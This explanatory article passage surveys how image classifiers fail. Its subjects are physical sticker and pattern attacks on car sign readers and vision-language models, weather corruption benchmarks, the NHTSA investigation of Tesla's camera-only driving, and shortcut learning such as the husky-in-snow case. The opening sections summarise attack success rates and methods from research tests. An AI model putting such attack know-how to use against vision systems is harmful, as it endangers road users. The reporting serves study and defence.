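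One reason is what the researchers call spatial memorization, which they observed in three of the four cars. Once such a car has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign in memory even if the camera stops detecting it. To hide a stop sign, an attack must therefore fool the network in practically every frame. The stickers in the drive-by test worked in 84.8% of frames. If a car checked 20 frames and the frames were independent, the chance of fooling all 20 would be about 4%. The real chance would be higher because neighbouring frames look alike. Under the majority vote that Lu and colleagues had in mind, the same stickers would usually succeed.

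Memory helps the attacker, however, when the goal is to make the car see a false sign. If a pattern passes for a stop sign in one frame in ten, the chance of at least one false reading in 20 independent frames is about 88%. In a statement from UC Irvine (2025), Wang said memorization made faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected".

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth car didn't have it and still resisted. Poor transfer probably accounts for part of the rest. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an older attack that makes detectors see a false stop sign. The attack succeeded 98.6% of the time on the detector it was made for, but usually less than 5% of the time on others.

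The same team then made patterns that transferred much better, fooling eight research detectors 82.7% of the time on average. They used an image generator, so the patterns looked more like logos or street art than coloured noise. The researchers showed such images to 121 people, and 21% saw a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs. The team also drove two production cars past the patterns on a sunny afternoon, ten times in each scenario. In 97% of the passes, a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" sign appeared on the car's display.

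That figure doesn't show that cars became easier to fool within a year, because the new patterns only had to create signs. Creating a sign is easier than hiding one when the car has a memory, and the earlier tests included both. Ma and colleagues also watched the display rather than the brakes. They tested braking only in a simulator, where the car stopped for a false stop sign in all ten runs.

Sticker attacks like those of 2017 still work on research networks. For *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers stuck two printed bars on a real Speed Limit 35 sign, covering about 19% of its surface, and photographed it from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres. Four standard networks read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and versions of the same networks with a new defence did so in 12. Sixteen readings of one sign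 are weak evidence for the defence. The researchers also hadn't designed the bars for the networks they tested, so an attacker with direct access to the networks might do better.

### Commercial AI models and ordinary use

Perturbed images also mislead commercial vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *One Attack to Fool Them All* that such images misled ten frontier models in 77.1% of attempts on average.

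All these results come from researchers' own tests. As of December 2026, there appears to be no well-documented case of anyone maliciously using a crafted image against a sign reader or a commercial model in ordinary use. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (2026) describes the closest thing, an August demonstration in which a patterned wrap reportedly stopped roadside cameras from recognising a car. A driver whose car misses a stop sign has little reason to suspect a sticker, so the lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one.

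Sign readers also fail without an attacker. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested how well five detection models found stop signs, mostly in simulation. They varied the weather and time of day, and covered or defaced some signs. Poor light, such as in fog or under a low sun, hurt detection the most.

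## What does falling snow do to a classifier?

A snowflake close to the lens hides whatever is behind it, and if it moves while the shutter is open, it leaves a bright streak. Flakes further away are too small to show up individually, so they merge into a pale haze that reduces the contrast between dark and light areas.

A veil of falling snow weakens the edges in a picture. Suppose a black letter on a road sign has a pixel value of 40 and the paint next to it has a value of 200, a difference of 160. If 60% of the sign's light gets through and white snow, with a value of 255, supplies the other 40%, the two values become 126 and 222. The difference falls to 96, which leaves a network that relies on this edge with a 40% weaker signal. A flake that covers the edge hides it completely, and each streak of snow adds edges that aren't part of the sign.

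### Snow made by a program

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test that measures such effects. It consists of ImageNet's held-back validation photographs, damaged by 15 "common corruptions" such as snow, frost, fog, blur and sensor noise, each at five levels of severity. A network may not train on these corruptions, because the test measures how well it handles types of damage that weren't in its training data.

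The code released with the benchmark makes snow by scattering random specks over a blank layer and smearing them into slanted streaks. It then mixes the photograph with a brighter greyscale copy of itself, which fades the colours and pushes light areas towards pure white, and adds the streaks on top. Higher levels have longer streaks and more of the greyscale copy. The code doesn't account for distance, so the snow is as thick in front of near objects as far ones. None of the snow settles on anything.

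Hendrycks and Dietterich score a network by its corruption error, which compares its mistakes with those of AlexNet, the early ImageNet network. For snow, the formula is

$$CE_{\text{snow}} = \frac{E_1 + E_2 + E_3 + E_4 + E_5}{A_1 + A_2 + A_3 + A_4 + A_5}$$

where *E*₁ to *E*₅ are the network's error rates at the five snow levels and *A*₁ to *A*₅ are AlexNet's. Here is an example with invented error rates.

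| | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sum of levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer network | 24% | 45% | 60% | 65% | 70% | 75% | 315 |
| AlexNet | 44% | 65% | 80% | 85% | 85% | 90% | 405 |

The corruption error is 315 divided by 405, or 78%. This means that the newer network makes 78% as many mistakes as AlexNet on snowy pictures, not that it gets 78% of them wrong.

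A second score, the relative corruption error, measures how much snow raises a network's error rate compared with AlexNet's. It is calculated by subtracting each network's clean error rate from its error rate at every snow level, adding up the differences, and dividing the network's total by AlexNet's. The newer network's five increases add up to 195 percentage points and AlexNet's to 185, which gives 105%. So a network can make fewer mistakes than AlexNet on snowy pictures even if snow raises its error rate more.

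Something similar happened with real networks. The table gives corruption errors as percentages of AlexNet's.

| Network | Clean error rate | Snow | Frost | Fog | Gaussian noise | Mean of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 89 | 86 | 75 | 89 | 88.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 86 | 84 | 78 | 87 | 84.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 78 | 75 | 66 | 80 | 76.7 |

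On clean photographs, ResNet-50 makes 55% as many mistakes as AlexNet. In snow it loses much of that advantage, making 78% as many. Its relative score, averaged over all 15 corruptions, is 105.0%, which means that corruption raises its error rate slightly more than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet had come almost entirely from better overall accuracy, and that resistance to corruption had barely changed. Some larger designs did better, including ResNeXt-101, which had a mean corruption error of 62.2% and a relative score of 80.1%.

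Each score in the ResNet-50 row is the model's errors divided by AlexNet's errors on the same corruption, so the row doesn't show which weather is hardest for ResNet-50. Its scores of 66 for fog and 78 for snow mean that it improved on AlexNet more in fog. It might still make more mistakes in fog than in snow if AlexNet was especially bad at fog.

### Traffic signs at five levels of snow

A mislabelled road sign might do more harm than a mislabelled photograph of a dog. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested sign classifiers on CURE-TSR, a collection of about 2.2 million real and computer-generated pictures of 14 kinds of traffic sign, with snow and rain at five levels of severity. They trained small networks on 19,610 undamaged pictures, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and tested them on 3,334 pictures at each level. They trained each network five times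 from different random starting points and averaged the results.

They compared ordinary training with several methods meant to make a network sturdier. Adversarial training adds pictures altered by projected gradient descent, the many-step attack, here with a budget of 8/255. AugMix adds pictures altered by random mixtures of simple image operations. The other methods use a generator, a second network that has learned from data how weather changes a picture. It takes a clean picture *x* and a list of numbers *z*, which sets how the snow looks, and produces a snowy version *G*(*x*, *z*). The aim is to find weights θ for the classifier *f* that solve

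$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{z}\; L\big(f_{\theta}(G(x,z)),\, y\big)\right]$$

In words, the classifier should have a low loss *L* for the correct label *y* even in the most misleading snow that the generator can make. Finding that snow exactly is too hard, so the researchers tried three approximations:

- MDA, which draws one random *z* for each picture
- MRT, which draws ten and keeps the one with the highest loss
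- MAT, which runs ten steps of projected gradient descent on *z*

Like the attack on the panda, MAT searches for the worst case, but it can change only how the snow looks and can't set individual pixel values. The table shows results for both kinds of weather at the heaviest level. The generator methods in the table were trained on level 5 weather.

| Training method | Snow: accuracy | Snow: calibration error | Rain: accuracy | Rain: calibration error |
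|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | below 70% | above 30% | 57.9% | above 30% |
| Adversarial training | below 70% | above 30% | 54.0% | above 30% |
| AugMix | about 55% | 32% | 29.7% | 54.6% |
| MDA | 76.1% | about 20% | 59.2% | 20–22% |
| MRT | 76.2% | about 20% | 59.5% | 20–22% |
| MAT | 75.8% | about 20% | 62.8% | 20.6% |

Accuracy fell mostly at the heavier snow levels. The network trained against tiny crafted changes (adversarial training) still classified 96.6% of signs correctly in level 2 snow, but less than 70% at level 5. MRAT, a hybrid method that picks the worst of ten random snows and then refines it by gradient steps, scored 97.2% at level 2, so there was little left to gain in light snow. Adversarial training gave no clear protection against heavy snow, and in rain it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

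AugMix did worse than no special training, but that result needs some caution because Martínez-Martínez and colleagues replaced its original loss function with a simpler one. The generator methods also had an advantage, since their networks were trained on learned imitations of the weather in the test. The small differences between these methods in snow don't mean much. A statistical test found no significant difference in accuracy or calibration between MDA and MAT in snow, although MAT takes far longer to train.

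Training on the heaviest weather wasn't always best. In level 5 snow, MRT and one of the hybrids scored two to three percentage points higher after training on level 5 than after training on level 2. But in level 5 rain, MAT scored 70.2% after training on level 2 and 62.8% after training on level 5.

Calibration error measures how far a network's confidence is from its success rate. To compute it, the researchers sorted the test pictures by confidence into groups of equal size. They took the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, then averaged the gaps. If a network is on average 90% confident about a group of signs and gets 60% right, the gap is 30 points.

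Calibration got much worse as the snow got heavier. The adversarially trained network's calibration error rose from 4.7% at level 2 to over 30% at level 5, so a confidence threshold that worked in light snow would accept many wrong answers in heavy snow. The generator methods cut the error at level 5 to about 20%, but the networks were probably still far too confident. If the whole gap is overconfidence, MDA's 76.1% accuracy and 20% calibration error imply an average confidence of about 96%. The same calculation for the ordinary network also gives more than 90%. The extra training seems to have made the networks more accurate without making them much less confident when they were wrong.

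These results all come from one collection of signs and one kind of small network, so the percentages may not carry over to the larger networks in cars.

### Adding snow little by little

Five fixed levels give only a rough idea of where a classifier starts to fail, and streaks on top of a photograph leave out the snow that lies on things. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to make both problems smaller. For each of 100 ImageNet classes they trained a small set of extra weights that captures the difference between a picture of the object and a picture of the object in heavy snow. They then added those weights to the generator's own in varying amounts:

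$$\theta^{*} = \theta + s \cdot \theta_{\text{snow}}$$

With the scale *s* at 0, the generator makes an ordinary picture. As *s* rises, snow first appears in the surroundings and eventually covers the object. The researchers switched off the extra weights for the first quarter of generation, when the picture's layout forms, so that the object would stay roughly the same while the weather changed.

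An image generator can also make the object unrecognizable. If the snow turns a truck into a white lump, a classifier that doesn't label it a truck hasn't made a mistake. Dünkel and colleagues therefore ran four automatic checks on every picture and threw out those that failed at least two. In a study with human viewers, about 1% of the remaining pictures no longer showed the right object. The full collection has 192,168 pictures and covers 14 changes, six involving weather or airborne dust and eight involving artistic styles such as cartoons.

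For each starting picture, the researchers recorded the failure point, which is the smallest scale at which the classifier gives a wrong label. If a network recognises a truck at scales 0.5, 1 and 1.5 but not at 2, the failure point is 2. With snow, failures increased gradually as the scale rose. With the cartoon style, a large share of pictures failed at around 1.5, possibly because the networks switched to ImageNet's "comic book" class.

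In a separate test with ten kinds of object, a ResNet-50 stayed about 95% accurate up to a scale of 1.5, where snow covers parts of the surroundings, and became less accurate from a scale of 2. Fog lowered accuracy the most. Dünkel and colleagues think this is because fog can hide the object almost completely. Choosing among ten labels is much easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000, so a classifier for all of ImageNet may start to fail at a lower scale.

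The benchmark covers more than 40 classifiers, many of them newer than those in the first ImageNet-C tests. Averaged over all 14 changes, the relative corruption error was 79% of AlexNet's for ResNet-152, 69% for ConvNeXt, 61% for DeiT3 and 57% for VMamba, all trained on the same pictures. These newer designs lose less accuracy than AlexNet, but ViT, which is similar in size to DeiT3, scored 93%, and Dünkel and colleagues credit DeiT3's advantage to a more modern training recipe. The averages include more art styles than weather, so they are only a rough guide to snow.

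### Does artificial snow predict real snow?

Artificial snow is hard to compare with real snow because nobody can photograph the same street in the same light with and without a snowstorm. The closest substitute for such paired photographs is OOD-CV, a collection of real photographs of ten kinds of object. According to Dünkel and colleagues, it is the only real-world collection with accurate labels for separate kinds of weather. They trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's training pictures, then tested the network on the collection's snow, rain and fog photographs and on generated pictures of the same objects.

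The network did worse on the real photographs than on the generated ones, even at 3.0, the strongest scale Dünkel and colleagues tried. They attribute this to other differences in the real collection, such as smaller, noisier or lower-quality pictures. That is plausible, and they found signs of such differences, but this comparison can't rule out that the generated weather was simply too easy.

Asking an image generator for snow may also change the background, because the generator learned from photographs in which snow appears with particular scenery. If the classifier then mislabels the picture, the cause may be the scenery rather than the falling snow.

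Another approach is to tune artificial snow to measurements of real snow. Hasan and Peng (2026) did this in *CrowdCC*, for programs that count people in crowds, by keeping the brightness and colour strength of their artificial flakes within the ranges they found in real snowy pictures. This makes the flakes look right, but it doesn't change anything else in the scene. Hasan and Peng also warn that a "high" level of one corruption needn't be as hard as a "high" level of another.

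Real winters change how cars and people look. *Addressing Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles on Winter Roads*, an article by Rajamani for the University of Minnesota, describes vehicles with snow piled on top and pedestrians bundled up in winter clothing, both of which can confuse programs that track cars and people well in sunshine. Using a test vehicle, his team also found that snow stays longer on lane markings than in the middle of the lane, where tyres melt it. Real snow can therefore hide the markings that a lane-keeping system needs, while ImageNet-C scatters its flakes at random.

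A good score on artificial snow is evidence only that a classifier tolerates streaks and whitening. Its error rate in a real winter could be considerably higher, and the one direct comparison suggests that it is.

### Cars that drive by camera

A car in a snowstorm can go wrong in three ways that are easy to mix up:

- A blocked camera: snow or ice covers the lens, or the air is so thick that the picture holds almost no information. No classifier could do well, so the car should notice the problem and warn the driver.
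- A missed detection: the camera records at least part of an object, but the software doesn't register that anything is there.
- A wrong label: the software finds the object and names it incorrectly.

ImageNet-C and CURE-TSR measure only wrong labels, but the other two kinds of failure may matter more on the road. For instance, Rajamani explains that a lane-keeping system may not engage when snow covers the lane markings. This is inconvenient but safer than steering along the wrong line.

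Other sensors help with some of this. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and, with a detailed map of the area, can locate the lane even under snow. Such maps take a lot of work to make and update, so they usually cover only small regions. Falling snow also reflects the laser pulses, which makes lidar less reliable during a storm.

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies on cameras alone. It steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and added software that is meant to detect when the camera images aren't clear enough and alert the driver. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating that software since October 2024, when it knew of four crashes.

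On March 18, 2026, the regulator upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more incidents that may be related. In the crashes investigators had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of the same kind, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The pattern is that FSD missed vehicles and failed to recognize that its cameras were impaired, rather than that it mislabeled what it detected.

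Tesla started work on an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also suspects that it doesn't know of every crash, because limits in Tesla's data made crashes hard to identify consistently.

The investigation provides evidence about poor visibility in general more than about snow. NHTSA lists glare, fog and airborne dust as typical conditions, but not snow. Snow comes up only indirectly, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter NHTSA sent to Tesla on July 2. In it, NHTSA quotes a public post in which Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether this matches what the system can do in testing and on the road. NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD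 Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes an engineering analysis as the last investigative step. The title refers to an internal Tesla document that NHTSA considers relevant to the limits of camera-only driving. Tesla asked for more time, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave it until September 23 to answer eight of the 24 requests. As of December 2026, NHTSA appears to have neither closed the investigation nor announced a resulting recall.

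## Why did a classifier take a husky for a wolf?

Snow can mislead a classifier even when the animal is in plain view. In the best-known case, a classifier labelled a husky "wolf" because the dog stood in snow. The flaw was deliberate, though people often retell it as an accident. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) built the bad classifier to see whether people would notice what was wrong with it.

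The researchers picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They trained a logistic regression on the output of the early layers of a pretrained Inception network. Early layers respond mostly to edges and patches of colour, so the classifier probably had little besides the snow to tell the two animals apart. On 60 more photographs, it labelled the animal a wolf if there was snow, or a light area at the bottom of the picture, and a husky otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

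The researchers then showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 people with a background in machine learning. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The participants said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with the regions that had led to each answer, and answered the questions again.

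| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The group was small, and no comparison group answered twice without seeing explanations, so some people may have changed their minds just because they were asked again. Still, it's striking that 15 of the 27 didn't mention the background at first, even though one of the errors was a husky in snow.

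The retelling may come partly from how the researchers presented the work. Singh's slides for *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions* show the animals with the remark "Only 1 mistake!" before revealing the snow detector. The experiment tested whether people can spot such a fault, not how often classifiers develop one by accident.

The explanations came from LIME, a method introduced in the same paper. LIME divides a picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. It gets the classifier's "wolf" score for every copy, then fits a simple formula in which each visible patch adds or subtracts a fixed amount, called its weight. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. If hiding the snow lowers the score sharply and hiding the head barely changes it, the snow gets a large weight. LIME doesn't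 need access to the network's internal parameters, but it can find only causes that lie in particular patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", which LIME can't explain because the tint of the whole picture matters.

### A snow detector with 95% accuracy

The snow behind the wolves is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training pictures but isn't part of the object. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues made the term standard with *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

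Suppose a developer collects 500 photographs of wolves, 95% of them in snow, and 500 of huskies, 5% of them in snow. A program labels a picture "wolf" if it detects snow and "husky" otherwise. The table shows how the program does on these pictures and on a second collection in which the correlation is reversed.

| | Training pictures | Correct | Reversed collection | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
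| Wolves in snow | 475 | 475 | 25 | 25 |
| Wolves without snow | 25 | 0 | 475 | 0 |
| Huskies in snow | 25 | 0 | 475 | 0 |
| Huskies without snow | 475 | 475 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 1,000 | 50 (5%) |

The classifier would also get about 95% right on a test set held back from the first collection, so the usual check wouldn't reveal the problem. A classifier that relied only on the animals and got 90% right would look worse on that test, although it would still get 90% right on the reversed collection.

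A real network can combine both cues, and how it weighs them depends partly on which is easier to learn. A LessWrong post, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, reports that when two cues agree throughout training, models usually follow the stronger one.

### Animals in new places

Classifiers can pick up background cues without anyone intending it, though outside the laboratory it is hard to separate the effect of the background from that of everything else that changes with it. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered when something warm or moving passes. Each camera has a nearly constant background, and no photographer chooses the shot. The researchers trained Inception v3 to recognise 15 kinds of animal at ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it at the same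 locations on other days and at nine new ones.

The error rate was 19.1% at the familiar locations and 41.0% at the new ones, though the mix of species was similar. The researchers then cropped the pictures to a box around each animal, which removed most of the background. The error rates fell to 8.1% and 19.6%, so the rate at new locations was still more than double. Either the background left in the box was enough to mislead the network, or other differences mattered, such as the lighting or the type of camera.

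Beery and colleagues also tried a commercial image-labelling service, Clarifai, on a few photographs of cows. It labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. Its top five labels for one beach scene with cows were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". These examples are hand-picked, so they show that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

Swapping the background while keeping the object gives cleaner evidence. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of ImageNet pictures in nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and fish, and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures. Pasting can cause errors, so they compared backgrounds from pictures of the same class with backgrounds from a random class. With the random backgrounds, accuracy was 6 to 14 percentage points lower for networks trained on ImageNet and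 13 to 22 points lower for networks trained only on the nine classes. Networks trained only on backgrounds got 40% to 50% of the original pictures right, compared with 11% for guessing.

The researchers also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network answer with the background's class. A single insect background could make the network label up to 52% of the other objects as insects. As with the panda, someone had to search for these failures, but the backgrounds came from ordinary photographs and no pixel pattern was computed, so the failures are partly crafted and partly natural.

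### Bears on and off the snow

CounterAnimal is a collection of unedited animal photographs. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built it for *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* to test CLIP, a family of models trained on pictures and captions from the web. CLIP classifies a picture by adding each label to a phrase such as "A photo of" and choosing the result that best matches the picture. The researchers took photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife, and sorted them by background. For each of 45 kinds of animal, they kept photographs in a common setting and in a less common but plausible one.

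One CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% of those in trees. These gaps are larger than a fair sample would give, because the researchers used the same model to choose the pictures. They kept only animals for which its accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds, then used the backgrounds where it did best and worst. Results from models that weren't used in the selection give a better estimate of how much the background affects accuracy.

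| Model | Training pictures | Common setting | Less common setting | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B, from the web | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B, strictly filtered | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, a larger design | DataComp-1B, filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

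All of them lost accuracy. Larger CLIP models and those with better-filtered training pictures lost less, but more training pictures alone didn't reliably help. Wang and colleagues were surprised that the ImageNet networks held up better, since CLIP usually does well on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. But they had chosen the photographs because they were hard for a CLIP model, which biases the comparison against CLIP.

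They also offer a reason why captions don't prevent the problem. In a simplified version of CLIP with one object cue and one background cue, they proved that a strong enough correlation between the two makes the model match captions to backgrounds. In an experiment with objects on coloured backgrounds, training CLIP with captions made it no more robust than ordinary training did, even when the captions named the background colour.

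Researchers dispute how much of the CounterAnimal gap comes from backgrounds. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) hid groups of image regions from a CLIP model to see which ones its answers depended on. The model got 32.1% of the common-setting pictures wrong and 46.6% of the others, but they traced nearly the same share of errors to the background, 6.2% and 7.3%. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The two sets of pictures also differed in things like pose.

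The objection is good, but the 6% and 7% figures are probably too low. Agarwal and colleagues sorted errors by whether the decisive regions overlapped with the animal or the background. If the model's prediction depends mainly on the animal, and the scenery only decides between two similar species, that error would count as a confusion.

Their own benchmark, COVAR, controls the scene more tightly. An image-editing model placed objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings each. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, with almost no loss for some classes and more than 50 points for others. The editing model may also have altered the objects, so the setting may not explain all of that loss. They traced 15.6% of errors to the background. Across the CLIP models they tested, that share roughly doubled when the object was smaller in the frame.

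Researchers also disagree about how much larger models help. *From What to How* (2025) finds, like Wang and colleagues, that larger CLIP models handle misleading cues better. In COVAR, however, the background still caused about 30% of the errors that some of the largest models made on small objects. The title of *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) suggests a similar conclusion.

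In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (November 2026) measured how accuracy changes as an object becomes less related to its background. They erased the objects from 1,137 ImageNet pictures, filled the holes, and pasted in other objects, ranging from close relatives of the original to unrelated things. They measured relatedness by how similarly ten classifiers represent two labels. In all 35 models they tested, accuracy fell as the objects became less related, by 9 to 19 points from one end of the scale to the other. The curve looked quite different when they used distances based on a dictionary's categories, so the steady decline applies to visual similarity but not to every kind of relatedness.

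For a minority of backgrounds, accuracy instead rose as the object became less related to them. These were more often human surroundings than natural scenes. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations.

They also looked inside one vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a grid of patches. In some of its errors, many patches still pointed to the right object, but the network lost that evidence when it combined them into one answer. In most of the added errors, hardly any patches pointed to the object.

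### When is the background fair evidence?

A blurred white shape on sea ice is probably a polar bear, and Xiao and colleagues point out that people use this kind of context too. When Bersch and colleagues removed this context by putting objects on plain or noisy backgrounds, accuracy fell by 12 to 16 points. Xiao and colleagues estimate that their networks needed the background to get about 35% of the pictures right.

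A classifier can misidentify a clearly visible object when it gives more weight to the background. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) describes a test in which CLIP had to tell spiders from crabs. When the spiders were photographed against a beach, CLIP was right only about 42% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, give a way to put a number on this for vision-language models. They erase an object from a picture, say the television from a living room, leave the things that usually go with it, and ask the model whether the object is there. As a control, they ask about an unrelated object that is also absent from the same edited picture. The model's reliance *R* on the scene is the difference between the two error rates. A model that says "yes" to everything gets both questions wrong and scores zero, so *R* doesn't mistake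 a general habit of agreeing for reliance on the scene. The expected error in a new setting is then

$$E = E_0 + R \, d$$

where *E*₀ is the error on ordinary questions and *d* is the share of questions on which the scene suggests the wrong answer.

Whether a model's reliance on the scene is a serious fault depends on how often the scene misleads where the model is used. Suppose one model has an ordinary error of 5% and a reliance of 30 points, and another has an ordinary error of 10% and a reliance of 5 points. If the scene misleads on 2% of questions, their expected errors are 5.6% and 10.1%, so the model that relies more on the scene is the better choice. If the scene misleads on half of the questions, the expected errors are 20% and 12.5%, so the other model is better. The two models have the same expected error when the scene misleads on 20% of questions.

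The researchers preregistered tests in which most of the questions were misleading. On two collections of photographs, the model chosen by this sum had an error of 18.8%, compared with 30.4% for the model chosen by ordinary error. On a third collection, COCO, choosing by the sum brought no improvement, although the researchers had predicted it would.

### Removing a known shortcut

If developers know the shortcut, they can make it useless during training by giving extra weight to pictures that break the pattern, a method called group reweighting. In the wolf example, each of the 50 exceptions would count 19 times as much as a picture that fits the pattern, since 475 divided by 25 is 19. The snow detector's weighted accuracy then drops from 95% to 50%. A classifier that uses the animals and gets 90% of every group right still scores 90%, so training now favours this classifier.

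Researchers usually judge the result by worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. For the snow detector this is 0%, even if its average accuracy is high.

Reweighting requires a background label as well as an animal label for every training picture. It also requires some pictures that break the usual pattern, such as huskies in snow or wolves without it. The 20 photographs in the husky experiment included none, so no choice of weights could have fixed that classifier.

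Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue for a method that takes less work. Developers can retrain only the network's last layer, which turns its internal features into logits, on a smaller set of pictures in which the background doesn't predict the label. They need background labels only for that set. The method depends on the network having already learned useful features of the animal, which the old last layer underused.

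Other methods, including *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024), try to work without background labels. One simple approach is to train a network once, then train again with extra weight on the pictures it got wrong. In the wolf example, the snow detector gets exactly the 50 exceptions wrong.

A common test for such remedies is Waterbirds, which shows land birds and water birds against both land and water backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that a CLIP model without any such remedy recognised 88.3% of water birds on water but 70.1% of those on land. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tests a remedy in a harder case, where each kind of animal always has the same kind of background in the training pictures. The method first trains the model on synthetic pictures to represent objects independently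 of their backgrounds. The model then learns to tell apart pairs of similar animals from CounterAnimal, using training pictures that show, for example, one species only on snow and the other only on grass.

Developers can also break the correlation by editing the training pictures. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Its accuracy was 17.3 points higher than a normally trained network's on such pictures, and 22.3 points higher when the backgrounds consistently came from one particular wrong class. It was less accurate than the normally trained network on the original pictures, where the background is useful. This approach needs outlines of the objects instead of background labels.

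Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, remove the background from each picture before an already trained classifier labels it. A separate program outlines everything in the picture, and the classifier then labels only the main object, cut out from the rest. This reached 100% on UrbanCars, a test that pastes cars into city or country scenes along with a second misleading object, such as a traffic light or a cow. It is hard to tell which outline is the main object, however. One of their selection methods uses the correct label, which helps measure the idea's potential but is impossible in practice.

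*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) edits CLIP without retraining it. The method splits the weights of the last four layers into 4,096 components and describes each in words. A language model rates each description from 1 to 5 for how strongly it concerns a background or location, and the method deletes every component that scores 3 or more. This could also delete useful background evidence.

*Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) proposes training a separate classifier for each region. A general detector, trained on pictures from many places, finds the animals, and biologists label a modest number of local pictures to train the region's classifier. This also covers species that were missing from the original training pictures, which no correction for backgrounds can do.

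## Which other everyday changes cause confident errors?

A classifier can also fail when the camera angle is the only unusual thing in a picture. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested this with 3D models of 30 objects, most of them found on or near roads, such as a school bus, a fire truck and a park bench. Researchers can move and turn a 3D model while keeping everything else in the picture the same. The team drew each object on a plain background so the classifier couldn't use the scenery to identify it.

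In ordinary upright views, Inception-v3 recognised the objects 83.2% of the time, slightly more often than it recognises ImageNet photographs. When the objects were placed at random positions and orientations in front of the camera, the median accuracy across the 30 objects fell to 3.09%, the source of the often-quoted 97% error rate.

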